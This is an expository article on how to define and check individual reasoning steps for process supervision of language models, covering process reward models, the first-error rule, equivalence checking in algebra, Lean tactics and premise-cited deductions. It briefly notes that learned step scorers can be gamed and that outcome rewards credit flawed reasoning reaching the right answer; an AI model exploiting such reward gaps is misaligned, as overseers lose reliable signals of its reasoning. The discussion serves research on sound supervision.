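# Reasoning steps defined by their logic: proof tactics, single deductions and equation transformations

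## What makes a reasoning step logical, and why it matters for supervision

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they give an answer. People who train or check such a model can judge that writing in two ways. Outcome supervision looks only at the final result. Process supervision looks at the individual reasoning steps and asks whether each one is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the difference as two reward functions. For a solution of $M$ steps, with $r_i$ as the score of step $i$, they amount to:

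$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_M$$

An outcome reward is a single 1 or 0 for the whole solution. A process reward is the sum of the scores for each step, where each score depends on the problem and on every step up to and including that one.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to supply those scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one at OpenAI on human judgements of single steps and used it to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions to recent school and competition exam questions. Its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on whole solutions. The two models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical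 solutions for training. Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision has safety benefits, because people can follow step-level feedback more easily and it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

Outcome supervision rewards wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 is asked how much more likely a die is to roll above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 50% − 25% = 25%. GPT-3.5 computed 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, which gets both probabilities wrong but would still earn full reward under outcome supervision because the final answer is right.

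Process supervision also has problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a PRM, as a learned model, can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is sparse but hard to fool. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains why its developers gave up on PRMs for large-scale training. It lists gaming and the difficulty of telling whether an intermediate step is correct, but its first and more basic reason is that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning.

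### What a verdict attaches to

Most systems use layout-defined steps, which are marked off by the form of the text. According to *PDCR* (2026), a paper on rewards for models that reason about images, the most common rule starts a new step at every newline or after the punctuation that ends a sentence. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line so that its output could be divided by layout. The method takes little effort, works on any text, and is often adequate in mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says that line-by-line derivations tend to track logical progress, while program code, with its nested structure, does not. Nobody has settled on a better method, and *TRACES* (2026), which reviewed the ways of dividing model output, found no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

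*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in real output, with a solution about complex numbers cut at double line breaks. One unit reads, in full, "Similarly, for the second term, we have:". A judge can't call it right or wrong because it makes no claim, and the equation it introduces is in the next unit. A few units later, a single unit contains a chain of three equalities that loses a term $-i$ along the way, and the judge has to give one verdict for all three.

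Xiong and colleagues responded by having a language model split the text wherever its purpose changes, then trained their own model to write in such chunks. This avoids orphaned sentences, but it does not isolate individual inferences, because their rules allow a chunk to contain a whole self-contained calculation, such as an integration by parts.

It is hard to say how much harm comes from splitting reasoning into steps badly. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to train on process rewards with steps split by sentence, by newline and by explicit tags. None gave a useful learning signal on any of the three model sizes or either of the two datasets. The attempts also scored steps in different ways, and tags did no better than newlines, so bad splitting cannot fully explain the failures.

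### Premises, one inference, a result

A logically defined step is a step marked off by content: stated premises, one inference or transformation, and one result. It also needs a checker, meaning whatever gives the verdict. Ling and colleagues put the core of this in symbols. A step $s_i$ with premises $p_i$ has validity $V(s_i)=1$ if $s_i$ follows logically from $p_i$, and 0 otherwise. A chain $S$ of $M$ steps is valid only if every step is:

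$$V(S)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{M} V(s_i).$$

The definition doesn't specify what counts as one inference, and the unit varies by field. In algebra, it is one transformation of an equation. The current equation is the premise, an operation such as subtracting $2x$ from both sides is the inference, and the next equation is the result. For arguments in ordinary language, the unit is one deduction that cites by number the statements it relies on. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs written by people or programs. Its unit is one tactic, a command that changes the current goals by splitting, rewriting or closing one. The tactic's premises are the proof state, which lists the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove.

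Checkers differ in how strict they are and what input they accept. Exact arithmetic can compare two linear equations by solving both in fractions. A solver such as Z3 can check a step by testing whether the premises are consistent with the denial of the result; if no assignment satisfies them all, the step follows. A proof assistant accepts a step only if it can build a formal justification for it. A language model judges whether the step follows from the premises. It is the only checker here that can take ordinary prose without translation, and also the only one that persuasive wording can mislead.

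### Sound, useful, faithful

Suppose the task is to solve $4x+7=2x-5$, whose solution is $x=-6$. Adding 3 to both sides gives $4x+10=2x-2$, which doesn't bring us closer to the solution. The step is still locally sound, meaning that it follows from what it starts from, whether or not it helps to finish the argument. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses the term in this sense, counting a tactic that raises no error as locally sound even if the proof is never completed.

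Many PRMs learn mainly from a step's usefulness, which is separate from whether it follows logically. Xiong and colleagues label a chunk by letting the model finish the solution several times from that point and counting the share of correct final answers. The crudest version labels a chunk positive if any attempt succeeds. As they point out, this cannot distinguish a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, so they also tried labels based on the change. Both kinds of label depend on which model finishes the solution. When Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models complete the same solutions, the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps. By contrast, whether $2x=-12$ follows from $2x+7=-5$ does not depend on how well a model can finish the problem.

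Human labels can also mix the two properties. Lightman and colleagues' annotators could mark a step "neutral" if it was valid but a poor idea. Some tests now separate the two. According to *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), PRMBench scores detection of redundant steps separately from detection of logically invalid ones.

Fidelity is whether the formal version of a step or statement means the same as the original. If $4x+7=2x-5$ is miscopied as $4x+7=2x+5$, three valid steps lead to $x=-1$. Checking the steps won't catch the error, because it came before them. A mismatch can also be subtler. "Solve the equation" means finding the number that works, while the formal statement "if $4x+7=2x-5$ then $x=-6$" means only that no other number can work. In this case −6 does work, since both sides equal −17. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), one prompt for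 language-model graders has the grader check whether each step of a proof is valid given the earlier ones, and another has it check whether the proof solves the problem as posed. A grader can correctly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

### The first-error rule

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, partly to save human effort and partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision fair. The first-error rule labels that step and every later step incorrect. Kim and Yun apply it to Lean by counting every tactic $T_k$ with $k \ge j$ as failed, where $j$ is the position of the first tactic with an error. They reason that a language model generates text from left to right, so whatever follows a failed tactic continues from an invalid beginning.

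The first-error rule can conflict with local soundness. If someone drops a minus sign and writes $2x+7=5$, then $2x=-2$, then $x=-1$, only the first of these lines fails to follow from the one before it, yet the first-error rule counts all three as bad. Either way of labeling the steps is defensible, but a PRM trained on a mixture of the two will learn an inconsistent standard.

Models that correct themselves are a bigger problem for the rule. Yang and colleagues assembled two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one free of errors and one in which the model made an error and recovered. They measured how often existing PRMs recognised the solutions as correct. The best of the three they tried, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fell from 0.98 on the error-free set to 0.88 on the other, and Math-Shepherd's model fell from 0.79 to 0.27. Their alternative rule marks a step incorrect if it builds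 on an earlier error, and correct if it repairs the error or makes a sound fresh start. The question rarely arises in finished Lean proofs, which leave out failed attempts, but it arises constantly in free-form reasoning. DeepSeek's developers counted words such as "wait" and "mistake" and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### One argument, four ways

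Even with premises, inference and result in place, "one step" is not a fixed quantity. Here is the solution of $4x+7=2x-5$ as a paragraph:

> Both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 contain x, so we subtract 2x from each, which leaves 2x + 7 = −5. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 2x = −12, and halving both sides gives x = −6.

A program that cuts at newlines finds one step. One that cuts at sentences finds two, and the second sentence holds two inferences. As equations, the same argument takes three lines below the given one:

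$$\begin{aligned}4x+7&=2x-5\\ 2x+7&=-5\\ 2x&=-12\\ x&=-6\end{aligned}$$

That makes three transformations if an operation and the simplification after it count as one, but they can also be counted separately. *Proofs by calculation*, the opening chapter of Heather Macbeth's Lean textbook *The Mechanics of Proof*, solves the very similar $2x+3=x$ and writes the unsimplified $2x+3-x=x-x$ on its own line. Doing this throughout would turn the three lines into six.

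In the numbered format of Ling and colleagues, every deduction names what it uses:

```
#1. 4x + 7 = 2x - 5.
#2. The question asks for the value of x.
#3. (by #1) Subtracting 2x from both sides gives 2x + 7 = -5.
#4. (by #3) Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 2x = -12.
#5. (by #2 #4) Final Step: dividing both sides by 2 gives x = -6.
```

There are five statements here, of which two are premises and three are deductions. In Lean, one tactic is enough:

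```lean
example (x : ℚ) (h : 4 * x + 7 = 2 * x - 5) : x = -6 := by
  linarith
```

The first line declares a rational number `x`, a hypothesis `h` and the goal. The tactic `linarith` proves facts of linear arithmetic. A more talkative proof states the intermediate results:

```lean
example (x : ℚ) (h : 4 * x + 7 = 2 * x - 5) : x = -6 := by
  have h1 : 2 * x + 7 = -5 := by linarith
  have h2 : 2 * x = -12 := by linarith
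  linarith
```

This proof establishes three results but uses five tactics, because `have` is itself a tactic. According to Lean's manual, a `have` statement creates its own goal, which another tactic must close.

| Version | What counts as one step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | a line of text | 1 |
| Paragraph | a sentence | 2 |
| Equation lines | an operation with its simplification | 3 |
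| Equation lines | operation and simplification separately | 6 |
| Numbered deductions | a deduction with cited premises | 3 |
| Lean, single call | a tactic | 1 |
| Lean with `have` | a proved result | 3 |
| Lean with `have` | a tactic | 5 |

The single `linarith` call uses a different argument from the three-line solution. According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the tactic proves an equality by proving two inequalities. To prove $x \le -6$, it assumes the opposite, written as $-x-6<0$, and rewrites the hypothesis as $2x+12=0$. It then looks for multipliers that make the terms cancel when the two are added. Twice the inequality plus once the equation gives a sum that is identically 0 but must also be less than 0, which is a contradiction. The proof of the other inequality is the same, with the sign of the equation reversed. The lines $2x+7=-5$ and $2x=-12$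 appear nowhere in this argument, so a verdict on the tactic carries no information about them.

The size of a step therefore depends on which moves a proof writer may use, and Macbeth chose those moves deliberately. The *Preface* to the textbook describes each tactic it teaches as one permissible "atom" of reasoning, which makes it an objective question whether a proof is fully detailed. The appendix *Transitioning to mainstream Lean* lists the restrictions. Students get `addarith`, a weakened `linarith` that cannot take multiples of an inequality. By that description, the one-line proof above would not be allowed.

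The process reward at the start of this section is a sum over steps, so if each correct step scores the same, the same solution can receive one unit of reward or six, depending on the rule set. Figures such as "95% of steps correct" also depend on the rule set and are hard to interpret without it.

Any choice of unit should therefore be judged by what checking it makes possible and what reasoning it excludes. Every checker described here can handle a linear equation without losing any of the argument. Ling and colleagues kept their deductions in ordinary language because, they argued, program code cannot represent much reasoning that involves quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), moral judgement or the word "likely". Lean has no difficulty with quantifiers. For moral judgement and "likely", Ling and colleagues used a language model as the checker and accepted its opinion in place of a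 proof.

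## Writing and checking algebra one transformation at a time

Each line of a checkable algebra solution gives an equation and names the operation that produced it. To check the line, a program compares the solutions of the equation before the operation with the solutions after it. For $4x+7=2x-5$ the full record is short:

| Line | Equation | Operation | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4x+7=2x-5$ | given | {−6} |
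| 1 | $2x+7=-5$ | subtract $2x$ from both sides | {−6} |
| 2 | $2x=-12$ | subtract 7 from both sides | {−6} |
| 3 | $x=-6$ | divide both sides by 2 | {−6} |

If line 2 is $2x=-10$ instead, the solution set changes from {−6} to {−5}, so the checker locates the error at that line.

*A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers* (Meadows, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses SymPy, a Python computer algebra library, to generate derivations in a similar format. Each step pairs the new equation with an annotation $[r, j, m]$, where $r$ is the operation, $j$ is the number of the equation it acts on and $m$ is the second operand, if there is one. The annotation for line 1 above would be [subtract, 0, $2x$]. Because the annotation includes an equation number, a step can start from any earlier equation.

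STACK, an online system that marks students' mathematics, checks line-by-line work without asking students which operation they used. Each line has to be equivalent to the one before it. In the example for students in STACK's *Reasoning by Equivalence*, the first line is the quadratic equation $x^2-4x-5=0$, the second is the same equation with its left side factored, and the third states the two roots, −1 and 5.

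### One-way steps and the checks they require

STACK's *The mathematics of equivalence reasoning* defines two equations as equivalent if they have the same solutions. If $S_i$ is the solution set of line $i$, an equivalence step has $S_i = S_{i+1}$. Subtracting $2x$ from both sides is one, and so is multiplying both sides by 5. Other legitimate steps guarantee only $S_i \subseteq S_{i+1}$: every solution of the old equation solves the new one, but the new one may have extra solutions. Squaring both sides is the standard case:

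$$\begin{aligned}\sqrt{x+2}&=x\\ x+2&=x^2\\ x^2-x-2&=0\\ (x-2)(x+1)&=0\\ x&=2\ \text{ or }\ x=-1\end{aligned}$$

The first equation has one solution, 2, but every later line has two, 2 and −1. At $x=-1$ the left side of the original is $\sqrt{1}=1$ and the right side is −1, and squaring removes the difference in sign. Each line follows from the one before it, so every step is locally sound. Any number that satisfies the first equation therefore satisfies the last line, but solving the equation also requires substituting both candidates into the original and discarding −1.

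Division can lose solutions. For example, dividing $x^2=2x$ by $x$ gives only $x=2$, although $x=0$ is also a solution. The new equation follows from the old one only if $x$ is nonzero, so the solver must either prove this or treat $x=0$ as a separate case.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, call such unfinished work an obligation. Under their rules, a step is valid if it is an equivalence, or if it may add solutions but the solver later tests every candidate in the original equation and discards the false ones. A step is invalid if it contains an arithmetic error, drops a valid candidate, adds an unsupported restriction or leaves an obligation open. This standard is sensible, but the verdict on a squaring step then depends on later lines. A PRM that scores each step from the text up to that point has no way to take into account whether the solver will test the candidates.

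*DeepLook* (2026) gives an example in which a baseline didn't meet the obligation to check its answer in the original equation, $\sqrt{x+2}-\sqrt{x-3}=3$. Squaring twice correctly gives $36x=124$, so $x=31/9$, which was the baseline's consensus answer from 512 sampled solutions. Substituting it back gives $7/3-2/3=5/3$, not 3, so the equation has no real solution. Sampling more solutions didn't help because they omitted the same check.

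Some systems record these conditions explicitly. *SymDiag* (2026) represents each step by its premises, its intended inference and a set of constraints, including domain restrictions. STACK computes the natural domain of each expression (the values for which it is defined) and shows it to the student. However, according to STACK's *Equivalence input assessment*, the system silently accepts steps that enlarge this domain. For example, simplifying $x^2/x$ to $x$ adds 0 to the domain, so the equation $x^2/x=0$, which has no solution, becomes $x=0$, which has one.

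Whether two equations count as equivalent also depends on which numbers are allowed and whether repeated roots are counted separately. Over the real numbers, $x^3=1$ is equivalent to $x=1$, but over the complex numbers $x^3=1$ has two more roots. The equations $(x-1)^2=0$ and $x=1$ have the same root, but the first has it twice. STACK lets a teacher choose real numbers for a question and uses a separate symbol for lines whose roots agree only when repetition is ignored.

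### How the program decides

Naming the operation makes checking much easier. Subtracting the same expression from both sides of an equation preserves its solutions, so if line 1 comes from subtracting $2x$, the checker only has to confirm that $4x+7-2x$ equals $2x+7$ and that $2x-5-2x$ equals $-5$ for every $x$. If the operation isn't named, the checker has to solve both equations or find some other way to relate them.

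Linear equations are easy to solve. The solution of $ax+b=cx+d$ is $(d-b)/(a-c)$ whenever $a\neq c$, and a program that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers computes it without rounding. Multiplying out a polynomial's brackets, collecting like terms and putting the powers in order gives its normal form. For example, both $(x+1)(x-5)$ and $x(x-4)-5$ become $x^2-4x-5$. Two polynomials are equal for every $x$ exactly when their normal forms match.

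Equality is harder to check when expressions contain roots, exponentials or trigonometric functions. A computer algebra system typically subtracts one expression from the other and applies simplification rules to try to reach 0. If it reaches 0 and the rules are sound, the expressions are equal, but they may be equal even if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) tries four SymPy routines separately on a candidate solution, with limits on how large an expression may grow, and counts any failure as "not solved". This is the safe choice, but it sometimes penalises correct work.

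A program can also fail because of how an expression is written. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a case in which SymPy-based checking failed to match $-4n\mathrm{i}$ with $-4in$, which differ only in the order of the symbols and the typeface of the imaginary unit.

Testing at random points avoids simplification. *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification* (Davis, 2021) describes choosing random values for the variables, evaluating both sides and checking whether they agree to within a small tolerance. At $x=1.6$, $\sin^2(\sin x)+\cos^2(\sin x)$ equals 1. Changing the second exponent to 3 gives 0.8657, which shows that the new expression is not always equal to 1. The test works for expressions that should be equal everywhere, but checking whether equations are true at a random $x$ does not reveal a mistaken step, because $4x+7=2x-5$ and the incorrect result $2x=-10$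 are both false there. The checker needs the named operation here too, to determine which expressions to compare.

Rounding sometimes makes numerical checks fail. Davis notes that with $x=10^9$ and $y=10^{-9}$, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives $(x+y)-x$ as 0 instead of $y$. A false equation can also pass a check if its two sides are nearly equal, as with $22\pi^4$ and 2143, which differ by less than $3\cdot10^{-6}$. For polynomials, though, exact evaluation at enough points can prove that two expressions are equal. A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots, so two polynomials of degree at most $d$ that agree at $d+1$ points are identical. *SCOPE* (2026), a system in which a language model plans symbolic proofs, verifies steps on a grid of points chosen partly from a bound on the degree.

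In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all $x$. The class contains expressions built from the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln 2$ and $x$ using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. A checker that covers this class therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", or it must treat some true steps as false. Davis considers the undecidable cases exceedingly rare in practice. In school algebra, unreadable notation and missing domain conditions are more likely to cause problems.

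### Equivalence does not limit the size of a step

The equations $4x+7=2x-5$ and $x=-6$ have the same solution, so a checker that only compares solution sets will accept the second written directly below the first. It will also accept $5x=-30$ as the second line, although no single ordinary operation turns the first equation into that one. If the checker ignores the column where the solver names each operation, the solver can write "subtract 7" beside any equation whose solution is $-6$.

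According to its documentation, STACK has no concept of step size, although its developers plan to measure the distance between lines. For now, a teacher can require a particular line. For example, a student simplifying $\log_5 25$ to 2 might have to show $\log_5 5^2$, and a search function looks for that expression in the answer. This works when someone knows in advance which line should appear, which is rarely true of a new problem or an unusual solution.

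A checker that enforces one transformation per step needs a fixed list of permitted transformations. Such lists have long been useful for automated algebra tutors, which need to solve problems in steps that a student can follow. In *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains*, Poesia, Dong and Goodman (2021) write that the solvers in these tutors either search over rules, and find only short solutions, or follow hand-written strategies. One search-based tutor was limited to four steps. Google's MathSteps library, which uses hand-written strategies, solved 76% of the paper's test equations.

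Their own list has 19 rules. Some change both sides of the equation, such as adding a term. Others rewrite part of one side, such as swapping the terms of a sum, applying distributivity or replacing $x+0$ with $x$. Each line of a solution gives the rule used and where it applies. The solution of $2+8x=-2x+10$ begins by subtracting $-2x$ from both sides and needs seven rule applications to reach $2+10x=10+0$, which most people would write as the next line. The solution of $-7=3-(-7)/x$ takes 20 rule applications.

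With so many small moves, solutions are hard to find. An equation has about 27 available moves on average, and a breadth-first search that could examine ten million moves solved only 5.5% of problems. Poesia and colleagues trained a program called ConPoLe to choose among the moves. The rules determined which moves were legal, so ConPoLe only had to learn which legal moves were useful. It searches by keeping a limited number of promising equations at each depth. When it finds a solution, it learns to prefer the equations on the successful path to the alternatives it tried at the same depth. ConPoLe solved 92.5% of the 200 test equations without learning from any human solutions.

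A short list of rules limits the size of each step, but the rules need the right conditions to preserve an equation's solutions. The list's description of division allows any subterm as the divisor and does not require it to be nonzero. Dividing $2x=x$ by $x$ would leave $2=1$ and lose the only solution, $x=0$.

A list can also exclude useful moves. O'Keeffe's program, which learns by trial and error on some of the same equations, can add, subtract, multiply or divide by any expression already in the equation, and can apply functions such as squares and logarithms. It can't complete the square in $ax^2+bx+c=0$ with these moves, because that requires adding $(b/2a)^2$, which isn't in the equation. O'Keeffe added a change of variable as a special move to get around this. Any fixed list will eventually need such additions, and someone has to decide how much algebra each new move may do in one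 step.

Citing rules remains useful when the goal is not to learn to search. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests language models on equational proofs in which each step lists the axioms that justify it. A machine can check these proofs without the model learning a proof assistant's syntax. However, a step can cite several axioms, so steps can become larger again.

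### Computer algebra in recent systems

Recent systems differ in how much of each step they leave to the computer algebra program. In *SCOPE*, the language model chooses an operation and its arguments, and a deterministic program carries it out. When the task is to write an expression as a sum of squares, each step subtracts one square and returns the remainder: $R_{\text{out}}=R_{\text{in}}-m\ell^2$. The program rejects illegal arguments and scores them as errors. The model can still choose a useless square, but it can't get the subtraction wrong.

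O'Keeffe's program divides the work the same way and adds a reward for each step. The reward is the decrease in the number of nodes and edges in the equation's expression tree, so it favours moves that shorten the equation. SymPy performs each move exactly, but nothing checks that the move preserves the solutions. The program masks divisions that would lose a root, and at the end it substitutes one candidate back into the equation. O'Keeffe states that the trace can be replayed and inspected but does not prove each line equivalent to the original. An equation with several roots counts as solved when the program finds one.

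A checker can also repeat a calculation after the model has written the result. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) does this for scientific problems, accepting a result if it matches to within a relative tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and has the right units. This catches invented arithmetic, but a correctly evaluated formula may still be wrong for the physics, so a neural model judges the choice of formula.

Letting the model decide when to use the tool is less dependable. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a critic model can call SymPy or Z3 while judging a step, but the model still gives the verdict. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) describes an attempt to have models write SymPy code to verify each of their own calculation steps. This corrected a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often disrupted the reasoning and made the results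 worse. On complicated problems, the models had trouble identifying which steps SymPy could check. Newer models use tools much better than those from early 2025, but the written step still has to be turned into input for the tool.

Computer algebra can also support outcome supervision. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code model, describes expanding the model's final answer and the reference answer into sets of equivalent forms, then checking whether the sets overlap. The same tools could compare adjacent lines of a solution, but here they are applied only to the final answer.

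### Exact checkers and model judges

Mazdarani and Toxtli tested how well three open language models judge each step in solving a linear equation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. The equations had the form $ax+b=cx+d$, with whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10 and one solution each. For every equation, a program wrote worked solutions, or traces, and an exact-arithmetic checker produced the correct labels.

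A trace could be correct throughout. It could contain one error that carried through to a wrong answer. Or it could contain an invalid step and then return to the correct answer at the end, which separates checking the process from checking the outcome. Each kind came in a standard version and an altered one. The standard correct solution of $4x+7=2x-5$ has the three transformations in the table at the start. An altered one first doubles everything:

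$$4x+7=2x-5,\qquad 8x+14=4x-10,\qquad 4x=-24,\qquad x=-6.$$

Other alterations were adding terms to both sides, moving terms to the right, dividing by a constant, multiplying by an expression containing $x$, and squaring both sides. For the last two, the trace included the required substitution check.

The models had to say whether the final answer was right, whether the whole trace was valid and which step was the first invalid one, if any. There were 1,080 standard and 1,080 altered test traces, with equal numbers of each kind. These are the percentages correct for the models before any further training:

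| | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, valid: accepted | 98.3 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Altered, valid: accepted | 24.4 | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Altered, error and wrong answer: rejected | 71.7 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| Altered, error but right answer: rejected | 72.0 | 73.9 | 84.2 |
| Standard, all: first error or its absence identified | 98.1 | 86.0 | 95.9 |
| Altered, all: first error or its absence identified | 24.1 | 14.4 | 19.8 |

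The three models rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of the valid altered traces. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity, meaning that the models often treat the first unfamiliar move as the mistake. GPT-OSS and Qwen rejected valid altered traces more often than invalid ones. Two thirds of the altered traces were invalid, so rejecting every trace would have scored 66.7% on validity. All three models scored lower. Malformed responses counted as wrong, which could account for some of the failures, but Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that formatting alone does not explain the drop.

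The unusual working also affected the models' judgements of the final answer, even though you can check an answer such as $x=-6$ by substitution without reading the working. When an altered trace contained an error but ended correctly, GPT-OSS marked the answer correct 67.8% of the time, down from 96.7% for standard traces. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the rate fell from 99.4% to 56.9%.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) points to a similar dependence on form. The models tested were much better at locating the first mistake in a student's solution when given a corrected version that kept the student's own approach. A standard reference solution helped less, in part because its steps often don't line up with the student's. In one example, the student took six steps and the reference solution took three.

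Mazdarani and Toxtli then fine-tuned the models on 27,000 labelled traces, two thirds of them altered. GPT-OSS got better at rejecting invalid altered traces but accepted only 23.1% of the valid ones. Phi-4-Reasoning accepted 97.5% of valid altered traces but rejected only 34.7% of altered traces with a wrong answer. A second method used 4,000 examples with explanations improved by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, keeping only explanations that preserved the exact checker's labels. With this method, Phi-4-Reasoning judged validity correctly on 96.8% of altered traces and correctly identified the first error, or that there was none, on 93.7%. On standard traces it judged validity slightly better than before, but its accuracy on the final answer fell from 96.5% to 89.1%. The same method lowered Qwen's accuracy on the validity of altered traces from 52.7% to 41.9%.

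Taking a majority vote over seven answers did not reliably help. For the original GPT-OSS, it cut final-answer accuracy on altered traces from 76.3% to 32.0%. Voting removes occasional errors but reinforces a consistent bias. For the fine-tuned Qwen, however, it raised first-error accuracy on altered traces from 44.9% to 81.7%.

So a model judge can learn to follow the logic of a step, at least on alterations like those in its training data. Mazdarani and Toxtli did not test alterations that were absent from training, and they ran each training method only once. The models were also small ones from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform. For equations that a program can read, there is still little reason to use a model as the judge. An exact checker needs no training, and it checks the doubled equation by the same calculation as the usual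 one, so familiar working gets no advantage.

### Before the first equation

Even a perfect checker of transformations can be used only once there is an equation. According to Sangwin (2019), Nadine Köcher and Chris Sangwin examined International Baccalaureate mathematics papers and found that line-by-line equivalence reasoning accounted for 36% of the marks. That is a large share for one kind of step, but many school problems also require the student to turn a description into an equation and then interpret the solution.

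In *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (2024), Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues separated these skills. They trained a small Llama model on textbook-style exercises in manipulating equations, then gave it word problems. They chose problems that the original model could already translate into equations, so the exercises only had to improve its ability to solve the equations. On problems that lead to quadratic equations with whole-number roots, its accuracy rose from 14% to 39%.

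One of their problems describes two swimming pools with a total area of 2 square metres. One is a square with side $x$, and the other is a rectangle measuring 1 metre by $x$. The equation is $x^2+x=2$, with roots 1 and −2. Both roots pass a substitution check, but $x$ is a length, so it must be 1. Suppose a model writes the rectangle's area as 1 instead of $x$, giving $x^2+1=2$. The roots are then 1 and −1, and discarding the negative one leaves the correct answer, $x=1$. Every transformation is valid and the final answer is right, so neither the step checker nor an answer check will detect the wrong equation.

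## Writing reasoning as single deductions with cited premises

A deduction in ordinary language can cover the step from the description to the equation, which the algebra checks missed in the swimming-pool problem. "The rectangle measures 1 metre by $x$ metres, so its area is $x$ square metres" has a premise, an inference and a result, and a reader who can see the premise can tell that an area of 1 would be wrong. A language model usually checks such deductions.

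Ling and colleagues call their numbered format, used earlier for $4x+7=2x-5$, Natural Program. After seeing one worked example, a model numbers the facts and the question, then writes steps that each cite as few earlier statements as possible. A solution to a problem about a leaking tank might look like this:

```
#1. A tank holds 70 litres of water.
#2. It loses 12 litres on Monday.
#3. On Tuesday it loses twice as much as on Monday.
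#4. The question asks how much water is left.
#5. (by #2 #3) Tuesday's loss is 2 × 12 = 24 litres.
#6. (by #2 #5) The total loss is 12 + 24 = 36 litres.
#7. (by #1 #4 #6) Final Step: 70 − 36 = 34 litres are left.
```

To check a step, a program copies only the step and the statements it cites into a new prompt and asks a language model for a yes or no. The prompt for #6 contains #2, #5 and #6, but not the 70 litres. Leaving out the uncited statements is called premise isolation.

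Let $QC$ be the numbered statements taken from the question. A step $s_i$ may draw on $p_i = QC \cup \{s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}\}$, and it cites a subset $\bar p_i$. As before, a chain of $M$ steps is valid only if every step is, but each step must now follow from its own citations:

$$V(S)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{M} V(s_i \mid \bar p_i), \qquad \bar p_i \subseteq p_i .$$

### A true step that fails

Suppose the model leaves out one citation:

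```
#5. (by #3) Tuesday's loss is 2 × 12 = 24 litres.
```

The statement and the final answer are still correct. But the checker's prompt now includes only the premise that Tuesday's loss was twice Monday's, not the premise that Monday's loss was 12 litres. An accurate checker therefore answers "no", and the chain fails.

GPT-3.5 made this mistake in a problem about rainfall. It correctly calculated April's rain as 0.81 − 0.35 inches but cited only the statement containing the 0.35. Ling and colleagues count the rejection of this step as a success, because they want the cited premises to be right as well as the result. That standard is reasonable for an audit but harsher as a training signal, because it penalises an incomplete citation as heavily as a false calculation.

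Natural Program also lets a step use common knowledge without citing it. If someone eats four apples a day, a step counting the apples eaten in November can use the fact that the month has 30 days, and the checker should reject a step that uses 29. The checker therefore has to decide whether an uncited number is common knowledge or a missing premise. Ling and colleagues show GPT-3.5 accepting ungrounded numbers in one case and failing to recognise grounded ones in another.

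A checker can miss errors even when the citations are complete. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies from her father and 19 from her mother. The question asks how many pennies she has, and the answer is 63 because "pennies" refers to coins. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. This step follows from the cited premise if "pennies" means an amount of money, and the checker did not catch it. This is a failure of fidelity, and comparing the step with its premise can't reveal it when the premise contains the same ambiguous word.

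### What GPT-3.5 gained from seeing less

Ling and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on six datasets of arithmetic, date and letter-manipulation problems. For each dataset they took 50 valid examples and 50 faulty ones, with human annotators deciding which were which. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. These are GPT-3.5's average results, in percent:

| What the checker saw | Valid accepted | Faulty rejected | Accuracy |
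|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, two worked examples | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| One step with all earlier statements, one example | 66 | 48 | 57 |
| One step with cited premises, no example | 75 | 31 | 53 |
| One step with cited premises, one example | 85 | 54 | 69 |

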